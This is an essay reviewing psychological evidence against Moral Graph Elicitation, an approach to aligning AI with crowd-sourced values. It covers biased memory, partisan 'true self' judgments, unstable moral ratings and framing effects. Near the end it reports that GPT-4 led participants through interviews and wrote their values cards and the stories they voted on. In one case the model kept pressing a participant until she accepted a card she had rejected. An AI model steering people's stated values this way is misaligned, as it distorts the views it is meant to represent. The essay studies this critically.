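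Even a biased memory may help someone become better. In *Memory and Counterfactual Simulations for Past Wrongdoings Foster Moral Learning and Improvement*, Stanley, Cabeza and colleagues (2021) studied how people reflect on past wrongs and imagine how they could have acted better, and they link this reflection to intentions to improve. A man who remembers his old lies as worse than they were may be more determined to be honest. His commitment to honesty would be real even though he would overestimate how much he has improved.

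### What would change if MGE used real stories

The 2023 trial avoided most of these problems because its participants judged fictional people. Participants relied on memory mainly in the interviews. The woman who felt her faith had matured since college was reporting her own growth, but her card recorded what she cares about now, and nobody had to accept that she had become wiser.

One clear advantage of real stories is that the people in them would have lived by both values, as Mill required of his judges, and could say whether they still needed the old one. A language model can only invent an answer. But voters would learn about the old value from someone who had given it up. The mother may describe her year of homework hours as miserable even though she and her son found it tolerable at the time. Voters would then be comparing curiosity with an unfairly negative account of discipline.

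Counting self-reports would also have the same problem as Mill's majority, because the result depends on which way people happen to be moving. Suppose that 60 parents have moved from discipline to curiosity and 40 have moved the other way, and that 90% of each group say they became wiser. Curiosity then wins by 54 votes to 36 only because more parents moved toward it.

A developer should therefore compare rates of approval rather than totals. If 90% of those who moved to curiosity thought they had become wiser, but only 50% of those who moved to discipline did, the difference would be some evidence for curiosity. Even then, parents may have absorbed the idea that mellowing with age is growth, while those who become stricter have no equally flattering way to describe their change.

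Chat dialogues could help with the memory problem if researchers instead used them to track how a person's values change. Suppose the mother told a chatbot in March that her son needed firm rules, and in September that she was trying to build on his interests. A program could compare the two statements without relying on her memory. Voters would then see the case she made for discipline when she still believed in it. They would still have to decide whether her new value was wiser, and whether she had learned it from her son or picked it up from the chatbot.

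## Do people call a change wise because they already agree with it?

Judging strangers avoids the problems of memory and self-flattery, but the people judging still have their own values. When a participant in MGE says that the narrator of a story became wiser, she may only mean that the narrator came closer to agreeing with her.

We can't distinguish these two meanings by counting votes. In the invented homework case, 55 of the hundred people already accept curiosity as a guide, and 62 say the move from discipline to curiosity was wise. Those 62 votes could come about in very different ways.

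| | Yes votes from the 55 who accept curiosity | Yes votes from the 45 who don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most voters report agreement | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Verdicts don't depend on the voter's own view | 34 | 28 | 62 |

In the second row, most people who don't accept curiosity still think the narrator learned something, but in the first row few do.

The first row isn't proof of bias. A mother who has tried both approaches and settled on curiosity will vote yes, and she may be right. Anyone who thinks a value is better should also think that adopting it is an improvement. But the developer then learns nothing from her vote except which value she holds.

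Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They note that the way GPT-4 writes the stories makes voters more likely to mean "wiser" in the intended sense, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Finding one's own values in strangers

The closest experiments concern the "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed and asked participants whether the change reflected who those people really were. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. Participants imagined someone "different from you in almost every way" who used to behave or think in one way and now did the opposite.

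The first study used changes that nearly everyone would call good or bad, such as a neglectful parent reforming or a good parent becoming neglectful. Participants rated how true the person now was to the deepest part of themselves. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 6.81 after a good change and 5.23 after a bad one.

The second study used changes that divide people politically. In four of them the person moved in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion. In the other four the person moved in a liberal direction, for example from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated how far something deep within the person had always been calling them to change. Lee and Feldman obtained these averages:

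| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals tended to think that strangers who became more liberal had found their true selves, and conservatives thought the same of strangers who became more conservative. Independents hardly distinguished between the two kinds of change.

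The political effect was much smaller in the original study. The match between a participant's politics and the direction of the change accounted for 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain, compared with 35% in the replication. Newman and colleagues required all 201 participants to call themselves liberal or conservative. Lee and Feldman let people choose "independent", which probably left more committed partisans in the other two groups. They also collected their data in 2022, by which time American politics may have become more divided.

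Participants' politics affected their ratings less when both sides could approve of a change. The average rating of conservative changes rose from 4.34 among the most liberal participants to 7.03 among the most conservative, while the average rating of liberal changes fell only from 6.22 to 5.54. The "liberal" changes included a greedy person becoming generous and someone no longer vandalising abortion clinics, and many conservatives would welcome both.

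Lee and Feldman also asked participants to rate how good people's true selves are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants gave themselves 82.8 and the average person 71.8. This suggests how the bias could work. If people assume that everyone is good deep down, and rely on their own idea of goodness, a stranger who comes to agree with them will seem to have discovered something that was already part of the stranger's true self.

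MGE's definition of wisdom is close to the idea of being true to oneself, although the two are different, and a reader could easily think that someone had become truer to himself but less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues count the move from discipline to curiosity as a gain because the person would probably see it as clarifying "what was really important to them all along". A voter who follows this definition has to decide what the narrator cared about deep down, which is much like the judgment that divided liberals and conservatives. So explaining the definition more carefully to voters might not remove the bias.

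People can recognise good reasoning that they reject. Conservatives, for example, scored higher on Rest's test when they answered as a left-wing radical would. But people may not make this effort unless someone asks them to.

### Thinking oneself better than average

Judging strangers by one's own values does more harm when people are sure of those values, and people generally seem quite sure of themselves. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, ten of them moral. On a seven-point scale, participants gave themselves 6.10 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.30.

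Some of this gap could be reasonable. People know a lot about themselves and little about the average person, so they might cautiously rate the average person near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how large a gap such caution would justify. Their method relies on most people being fairly typical. If nearly everyone describes themselves as honest, an individual who does has good evidence that others would too. The more typical someone's self-description is, the less reason they have to rate others very differently.

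The researchers then measured how strongly people claimed desirable traits and denied undesirable ones. For each extra point of a moral trait's desirability, participants rated themselves an average of 0.76 points higher and the average person 0.21 points higher. Given how they rated others, consistent reasoning would have justified an increase of only about 0.25 points for themselves, so almost all of the gap was unjustified. By this measure, 243 of the 270 participants (90%) irrationally inflated their moral qualities. For sociability, 50% did so, about what random error would produce, and the average inflation was zero.

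The calculation uses people's descriptions of themselves as the standard for what the average person is like. If everyone exaggerates their own honesty, a low opinion of other people might be accurate, and only the self-ratings would be wrong. Tappin and McKay acknowledge that self-ratings may not reflect real moral character. They object to people interpreting a vague word like "fair" generously for themselves and strictly for everyone else.

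None of the participants judged a change of values, so the study can't show that people use themselves as the standard when judging one. It does suggest that people who do so would see little reason to correct for it. Earlier research that Tappin and McKay cite found that people exaggerate their moral qualities more than their wisdom. If that's right, Klingefjord and colleagues chose well when they asked who became wiser rather than who became a better person.

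### Thinking more clearly about other people's problems

There is also evidence that judging strangers has advantages. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) is named after the biblical king who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly. In the study, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their partner had slept with one of their close friends or that this had happened to their best friend. They then thought about how the relationship would develop.

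The researchers scored the students as wiser if they saw the limits of their knowledge, looked for a compromise, considered everyone's perspective and could imagine several outcomes. Students thinking about their friend scored more than one standard deviation higher than those thinking about themselves.

In a second experiment, some students thought about their own imagined betrayal using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". They scored about as well as students who thought about a friend. A third experiment found the same pattern in people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80. The effect may vary between cultures. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that it was more apparent among Americans than among Chinese participants, although the difference was not statistically significant.

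These results support MGE's use of stories about strangers. Telling the stories in the first person probably does no harm, since students who imagined their friend's situation in the first person did about as well as those who used the friend's name. But the program chooses stories about values close to the participant's own. A strict father who reads a story in which discipline left someone exhausted may feel that it is about him and lose some of the benefit of distance.

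The experiments also measured something narrower than MGE needs. The students reasoned about a quarrel and didn't have to say whether one way of life was better than another. The scoring assumed that willingness to compromise was wise. Newman and colleagues' participants were judging strangers too, and their politics still affected their answers. Distance seems to help people who are hurt or have something at stake, but people can be calm and still take their own convictions for granted.

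### A shared idea of wisdom

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, found a good deal of agreement about who is wise. If "wiser" simply meant "more like me", people with different values should disagree widely about this. Participants compared ten people, including a scientist, a teacher, a 12-year-old and themselves, and said who was more likely to behave in various ways when facing a hard choice with no clear answer. They also rated how wise each person was.

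Two broad qualities explained most of the comparisons in all eight cultural regions studied. Rudnev and colleagues call the first reflective orientation, which includes thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and drawing on experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. People who seemed more reflective were rated wiser, with a correlation of 0.47, as were people who seemed more socio-emotionally aware, with a correlation of 0.23.

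Participants also rated themselves as less reflective than six of the other nine people. They evidently had a standard of wisdom that they didn't think they met, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "wise" just means "like me". However, they rated themselves above six of the nine on socio-emotional awareness.

However, the participants rated kinds of people, while MGE participants judge values. Someone in Morocco and someone in Japan may agree that a wise person thinks before acting but disagree about whether it is wiser for a parent to enforce homework hours or encourage curiosity, since a parent can do either thoughtfully. The agreement was also weaker on some points that matter to MGE. For example, paying attention to nature or divinity was related to the two qualities in different ways in different regions, and some MGE participants drew on religious guidance when answering the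 question about abortion.

People can also share a prejudice along with a concept. Across the samples, participants rated women as very slightly less reflective than men.

### When both parties choose a third value

In the 2023 trial, some Republicans and Democrats who had backed different values judged the same third value wiser. This is the trial's best evidence against the idea that people call a change wise because they already agree with it. The Meaning Alignment Institute concludes from this result that people put aside their ideological affiliations to focus on what is best overall.

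However, one voter from each party was enough for a case to count, so chance alone could produce many of these cases. If five Republicans and five Democrats judged the relevant stories by tossing a coin, at least one person from each party would say yes about 94% of the time. To show that the parties converge, the Institute would need to report how often people who backed each value voted yes and how often they voted no.

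Even if most of them voted yes, the result would be hard to interpret, because a values card records only the one value that came up in a short interview, and people have many others. A Republican whose card is about faith and a Democrat whose card is about autonomy may both already believe in listening carefully to a frightened young woman. If they then judge a card about listening to be wiser than their own, they have conceded something, but they may still be voting for a view they held before they read the story.

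The shortage of disputed edges may have a similar explanation. If the interviews get past slogans to values that most people can sympathise with, they would leave few comparisons on which the parties would disagree. Voters could then judge entirely by their own views and still agree. Similarly, in Lee and Feldman's study, politics mattered most for the changes that the two sides valued differently.

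### What the 89% agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues have a second result that might show people recognising wisdom beyond their own. The main text says that they showed each participant the participant's own value and two neighbouring ones from the finished graph, one that other voters had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise. 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position.

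In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues use the same figure to support a different claim. They write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. They refer back to the passage about fair positions for this result.

The two claims are different. A candidate who loses an election can accept that the count was fair and still think the voters chose badly. A strict father who sees discipline ranked below curiosity may accept that most people disagree with him and that the procedure treated him fairly. He may also be pleased that discipline ranked above the third value on the screen. The 11% who disagreed are just as hard to interpret, because some of them may have thought their value was ranked too high.

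The claims also involve different values. Participants saw their value's immediate neighbours, and the wiser neighbour was not necessarily the winning value. The appendix illustrates its claim with the woman who wanted the chatbot to help Christians follow the Bible. The winning value in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses personal conscience and a person's own relationship with their faith. She might have found the ranking fair without believing that personal conscience was a wiser guide than scripture.

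The difference matters because Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stronger claim. They say that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others had judged wiser, and infer that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than they are. That inference requires people to recognise a better value when they see one. The answers about fairness show only that participants were content with where their own value ended up. Klingefjord and colleagues could have tested the stronger claim by asking each participant whether their own value or the neighbouring one was wiser.

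### A preference that both parties share

If a larger trial showed most Republicans and most Democrats judging the same values wiser than their own, that would be good evidence against partisan bias, because the two parties' biases should pull in opposite directions. But it would not rule out a preference that both parties share. For example, in 1950, Republicans and Democrats might well have agreed that a secretary who learned to laugh off her boss's advances had become wiser.

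Under the successful values in the trial, the chatbot helps people work something out and avoids telling them what to do. Voters preferred igniting a child's curiosity to disciplining him. They thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition, and wiser to help people think critically about different viewpoints than to give them a list. One of the highest-ranked values for the question about abortion was "Informed Autonomy".

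Americans of both parties may simply like gentle, non-directive advice, especially from a chatbot, since someone who would accept a firm instruction from a grandmother or a priest could reasonably resent one from a machine. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation. Voters who have just spent ten minutes thinking about how ChatGPT should behave could apply their preference for gentle chatbot advice to a story about a person.

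People may also favour changes that they expect society to approve of. Lee and Feldman found that participants were somewhat more likely to see the true self in a change if they thought it fitted social norms. The correlations were small (0.21 for the liberal changes and 0.16 for the conservative ones), but a norm that both parties recognise would push their votes the same way. If most voters share such a preference, a majority vote won't remove it.

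Rudnev and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation. When two people seemed equally reflective, participants generally rated the more caring one as slightly less wise, unless both were very reflective. They rated the scientist as wiser than the teacher, even though they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring. Self-control was also part of their idea of a wise person, which should have helped discipline when it was compared with curiosity. So people don't automatically equate wisdom with gentleness, at least when judging people rather than advice.

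A preference that everyone shares may also be correct. Gentle advice could be popular because people have learned, from their parents and their own mistakes as parents, that orders often fail. If only Americans vote, we can't tell whether gentle advice is popular for this reason or because it suits American taste. Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how MGE would work in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. If people who expect elders to give firm guidance also judged the move to curiosity wise, American taste would no longer explain the result.

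## Would people give the same judgment again?

Individuals often change their moral judgment of a case within a week, even when nothing about the case has changed. If judgments about which value is wiser are as unstable, some arrows in a moral graph depend on the day participants logged in. By contrast, a taste that most voters share would at least give researchers the same result each time they asked.

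### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again. The researchers had changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious.

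| What the person could do | Correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure a shark from five swimmers to one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop a railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient to transplant the organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the rest go free | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
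| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| All six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Many of these changes are harmless, such as a move from 6 to 7. But on a typical dilemma, one person in seven switched between the two weeks from saying the character should act to saying they shouldn't, or the reverse. These people moved an average of 3.6 points out of a possible 6, so they weren't just making small shifts around the midpoint. The researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks, and 54% of those who remained reversed at least one of their six answers, so a careless minority can't explain the reversals either.

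A retest correlation can be low even when few people change their ratings. People changed their ratings least often in the transplant case, yet it has the second-lowest correlation. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, and presumably almost everyone condemned the surgeon, which left few differences to preserve. A transition story that nearly everyone approves of could have a low correlation for the same reason, even if hardly anyone changes their vote. The share of votes that change is therefore more useful for MGE than the correlation.

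The only earlier study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found on exactly this question, by Helzer and colleagues (2017), also got 0.66. But it correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Answers to ordinary moral questions are, on the whole, no more stable, even though the dilemmas are far-fetched and pull people in two directions. Retest correlations for other moral tests run from 0.44, for an interview in Kohlberg's tradition, to 0.87, for questions about family duties that Rehren (2020) includes in his comparison in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. Two more recent scales fall in between. *Moral expansiveness short form*, on how widely people extend their moral concern, reports 0.61 over five weeks, and *Moralized Rationality*, on whether people treat reliance on evidence as a moral matter, reports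 0.77 over two to four months.

### Who gets the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used the kind of comparison that developers collect to train AI systems. Participants read about two patients who differed in traits such as years of life to be gained and number of dependents, and chose which should get the only available kidney. They made 60 choices a session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, in shuffled positions. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but based their results on the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

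When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals picked their usual patient at least 99% of the time. In the controversial cases they departed from their usual choice more often, which Boerstler and colleagues put at 10% to 18% in their abstract and 10% to 15% in their discussion. These figures make people's answers look more repeatable than they are, because most surveys ask only once and can't show whether an answer is the person's usual one. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers in about 24% of pairs of sessions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

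The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. In the second study, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only a little more than the roughly 73% for models of two different people. Fitting errors explain some of the disagreement between sessions, since even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89% of pairs.

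Inattention doesn't seem to be the cause. In the controversial cases of the second study, participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Their choices were also least stable when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some participants may have been indifferent, in which case they made no mistake. They had to name a patient, whereas someone in the MGE trial who favored neither of two values could say "not sure".

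*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and their answers to repeated kidney cases changed 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the cases involved more trade-offs. These 404 were the people, out of about 1,400 participants, who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. They were probably more careful than average, so the general public's answers may change more often.

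### Noise or a change of mind?

People may change an answer because they have thought more about the question, not because they made an error. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third week, and 241 gave usable answers. People who reason their way to a new view should mostly keep it. But the odds of someone changing a rating between the second and third weeks were about three times as high if they had already changed it between the first and second.

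Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally last. This goes slightly further than their test allows, because the test doesn't show that people went back to their first answers, and someone who was still thinking could also change twice. Their other evidence is stronger. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for 17% of the changes between the first two weeks, roughly their share of the sample, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about who had changed from who reported a reasoned change of mind. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking weren't more likely to change either.

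If people were steadily revising their views, they should change more answers over years than over days. Rehren analysed data from 127 people who had judged the same moral statements twice, about two and a half years apart. Depending on the topic, 13% to 20% of their answers crossed the midpoint, compared with 14% for the dilemmas after one week. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that most people have a fairly settled position and that their answers vary around it from day to day.

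Some people do change in a consistent direction. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their more stable participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI developer should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the developer should follow their earlier ones. The choices alone don't reveal which happened, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

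This problem is worse for MGE than for a survey about kidneys, because MGE assumes that people learn. Suppose a mother votes that the move from discipline to curiosity was wise, then spends two years raising a teenager and votes the other way. Her second vote may be the better one, and a developer who dismissed it as noise would lose the kind of insight MGE is meant to capture. Few people learn that much in a week, so researchers who want to measure noise should keep the time between votes short.

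### The same case in a different order

The order in which people see cases can also change their judgments within a single session. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented two versions of the trolley problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one version, someone flips a switch to send a runaway boxcar towards one person instead of five. In the other, someone pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar to save the five. Of the participants who saw the switch version first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who saw the push version first.

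The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Even among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two acts as equal rose from 26% when the switch came first to 56% when it came second. (These figures include a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor.) Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among the philosophers who said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand.

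An order effect can be reasonable, because someone who has just condemned the push may notice for the first time that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. But 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the moral principle behind them, so they should have had little left to notice.

It is less clear whether such effects extend to people's general principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, but they did not find this again in the later study.

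Wording had an even larger effect than order. The same participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people at risk and a gamble with the same average result. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the question gave the number of people who would "be saved", and 79% chose it when the question gave the number who would "die".

Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that framing effects show moral intuitions are less than perfectly reliable, but not unreliable enough to cause trouble for moral philosophy. The trolley result can be read this way, since a difference between 24% and 45% means that order changed the answers of at least 21 people in a hundred and may have made no difference to the other 79.

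Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) reply in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't show how far framing affects people's judgments, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The 21 is therefore only a minimum. When they tested the same people under different framings, they concluded that the case against some moral judgments had become stronger. Another reply, *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), argues that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment even if they don't reverse it. That matters less for MGE, which records a vote but not its strength, although a weak yes could easily become a "not sure".

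Participants in the MGE trial read three stories in a row, so the first could have set the standard for the other two. If each participant got the stories in a random order, this effect would add random variation to the votes. If one story usually came first, it would shift most participants' later votes in the same direction.

### Defending a view one never held

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a magic trick to test whether people who can explain a judgment well really hold it. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. One was that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a means to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper then came off the form unnoticed, exposing reversed versions of some statements next to the participants' original marks. The surveillance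 statement, for example, now read "permitted". The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had said.

Participants failed to notice just over half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. Many then argued coherently for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing them.

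Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains. The experiment shows that a fluent defence of an opinion is poor evidence that the opinion is settled, but it doesn't prove that people have no moral views. Participants had good reason to trust the marks on the page, because a person's own handwriting is normally excellent evidence of what they said. Those who did notice a mismatch usually assumed that they had misread the question.

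In MGE, the most obvious concern is the values card, which a chatbot writes and participants approve. Nearly all participants in the 2023 trial felt well represented by their card, but Hall's participants also accepted statements that someone else had put beside their marks, including ones they disagreed with. Some people may therefore approve a card that misstates what they care about, especially if it is well written. Researchers could estimate how many by changing one line on a sample of cards and counting the objections.

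### How noise limits accuracy

Suppose a researcher had a perfect standard for the right answer to each dilemma, and compared people's ratings with it. How closely could they match? Psychologists treat an observed score, *X*, as a true score plus random error. The reliability of *X* is the share of its variation that comes from the true score, and a retest correlation estimates it. If *Y* is any other quantity, and the errors in *X* have nothing to do with *Y*, then

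correlation of *X* with *Y* = correlation of the true score with *Y* × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation of *X* with *Y* can't exceed the square root of the reliability. For the six dilemmas, this limit is √0.66, or about 0.81. This limit is higher than the reliability of 0.66 because the researcher compares one noisy answer with a perfect standard, rather than with a second noisy answer as in a retest. For the interview with a retest correlation of 0.44, the limit is about 0.66.

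If some people changed their answers because they had learned something, the ratings were more reliable than 0.66 and the true limit is above 0.81. Even 0.81 would be a very good result for a psychological test, so this much noise doesn't rule out accurate judgments. But ratings that consistently measure the wrong thing, such as squeamishness, could fall far below that limit.

### Steady totals, unsteady people

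A group's judgment can be much more stable than its members' judgments. In the invented homework case, 62 of a hundred people call the move to curiosity wise. Suppose that a week later 7 of them say no, while 7 of the other 38 say yes. Fourteen people have changed their answers, but the total is still 62. A developer who needs only the total might not care, provided the changes cancel out.

With few voters, though, a handful of changed votes can reverse the result, and the average edge in the MGE trial had at most 15 votes. If each voter had a 14% chance of switching between yes and no, as with the dilemmas, an edge that won by 8 votes to 7 would lose its majority in a retest about 40% of the time, compared with about 1% for an edge that won by 12 to 3.

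Close votes are probably even less stable than this. In the kidney studies, people rarely changed their answers about pairs on which everyone agreed, but did so far more often when the group was divided. For example, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time, but they also departed from their own usual choices about 14% of the time, so Boerstler and colleagues hesitate to call that patient the group's preference.

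Participants in all these studies judged what someone should do or who should receive something, not whether a person had become wiser. Participants in the 2023 trial judged their stories in a single session, so we can't tell whether they would have voted the same way a week later. The sorting study by Boom and colleagues is closer in subject, and its individual rankings were erratic, but each set contained different statements, so it wasn't a true retest.

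People's judgments about which value is wiser could be more stable than their judgments about trolley problems, because transition stories don't involve deaths and readers get an explanation of why the narrator changed. They could also be less stable, because "wiser" is vaguer than "should get the kidney" and many readers will never have thought about the two values before. If these judgments follow the same pattern as the kidney choices, people will be consistent about crude values but inconsistent when choosing between two good ones.

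## How far can the story or the AI that writes it steer the judgment?

Someone who could go either way between two good values is easily swayed. Influences in different directions would mostly cancel out. But in the 2023 trial, language models shaped nearly everything participants read before they voted, so any leaning the models had could have swayed hundreds of people the same way.

GPT-4 conducted the interviews and worded the cards. Language models also helped to merge duplicate cards, named the contexts and picked the pairs of values to compare. GPT-4 then wrote each transition story, so it set the direction of the move from one value to the other before anyone voted. Participants could answer that the narrator had not become wiser. But under the majority rule that Klingefjord and colleagues describe, if the story moves from discipline to curiosity, those answers can only prevent an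 arrow in that direction. An arrow from curiosity to discipline requires the model to write the reverse story too.

### What the story adds to the two values

The published story about discipline and curiosity shows how much a writer can add. The two cards and GPT-4's intermediate answers don't mention tiredness or boredom. The narrator's exhaustion with routines and delight in astronomy appear only in the finished story.

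The story also leaves things out. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to achievement, but never achieves anything through it. Following their interests never causes them problems, and they have no dull but necessary task to do. A participant who votes yes may only be agreeing that it is better to feel delighted than exhausted, which a strict parent would accept too.

Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories by comparing them to deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss an issue and learn from one another before deciding. A story gives voters the moral reasoning behind a move, so their vote is better informed. This is reasonable, because with only two cards, many people would have to guess why anyone might move from one to the other, and would probably pick the card they liked.

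The trial's participants, however, heard only from a narrator who had given up discipline, in a story meant to make that look like a gain. In a real deliberation, someone who still believed in discipline could reply. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge model bias as a limitation of their method.

### A card that its owner objected to

The model's influence begins in the interview. The Christian participant who called abortion murder had also said that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. When GPT-4 asked about her own past, she said she had thought mainly of herself and had not fully considered the outcome, but that she now thinks about how others would feel. After she mentioned the Bible, GPT-4 asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed.

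Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had never mentioned, and the consequences of not adhering. It leaves out the sacredness of life, the baby's pain and other people's feelings. She objected to the card because a Muslim or a Buddhist could also have approved it, and she considers their religions false.

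When GPT-4 asked whether she was satisfied with the card, she said no. She accepted it, but only for fellow Christians, after GPT-4 asked her to consider just her own conversations with ChatGPT. The published transcript shows only the original card, which doesn't mention Christians.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because the card is much less ideological than her first message. They chose it because a language model had rated that message the most ideological of all the replies about abortion, so it is a hard case and probably not typical. Still, her belief that the baby has a soul may have been her actual concern rather than a slogan that concealed a deeper one. Other participants could also vote on "Religious Adherence" without learning that she had rejected it as a general rule.

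The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that outsiders can audit how interviews become cards, and that this would make it harder for an AI company to manipulate the graph. Her transcript supports this, since anyone who reads it can see what the card left out. But auditing the interviews can't show how people would have voted after reading a different story.

Nearly all participants felt well represented by their cards, but people readily approve text that a model has written for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each person's opinion, and the writers had to make any edits needed for it to reflect what they thought. They changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version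 to their own paragraph, and about half of those times they said it reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the writers had used it. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning people about such effects didn't lead them to edit more.

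The writers weren't necessarily careless, since a polished paragraph can express an opinion better than a hasty one, and they had little at stake. The distortion also went the opposite way from the one in the Christian participant's interview, where the card was milder than her opening message. But MGE's voters are in the same position as Röttger and colleagues' readers, because they know other people's values only through text that a model wrote and those people approved. AI also made the writers seem friendlier, more hopeful and more alike. If GPT-4 did the same to the cards, the moral graph would understate the participants' disagreement.

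### The model's own moral taste

A model can steer people without anyone intending it to, by mentioning some values more than others. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and compared forum users' replies with those of ten language models. The ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for the users' top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the users'.

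That difference casts some doubt on one of the trial's main results. Klingefjord and colleagues use the rise of "Informed Autonomy" in the abortion ranking as evidence that the graph finds expertise. It was the most common value in the 60 interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion, though only about 13 of them (22%) produced it. GPT-4 asked the questions and chose the words, so although these participants may well have cared about autonomy, we can't tell how much of the emphasis was theirs.

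Russo and colleagues also compared the share of people who found a person's conduct acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The two shares were close when people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points on average for OpenAI's models. For example, if half the people approved, a typical model might approve in 84% of its answers, or in only 16%. The forum's users don't represent the public, but the pattern suggests that a model may give mostly the same answer to questions that divide people.

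If the model decides which way a story should go and nearly always favours curiosity over discipline, participants will mostly see stories that end with curiosity, even if people are divided over which is wiser. The model's preference may depend on small choices by the researchers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts were fairly stable when researchers made superficial changes to a dilemma, but often changed when they told it from a different point of view. How the researchers asked for a verdict, such as before or after an explanation, made even more difference.

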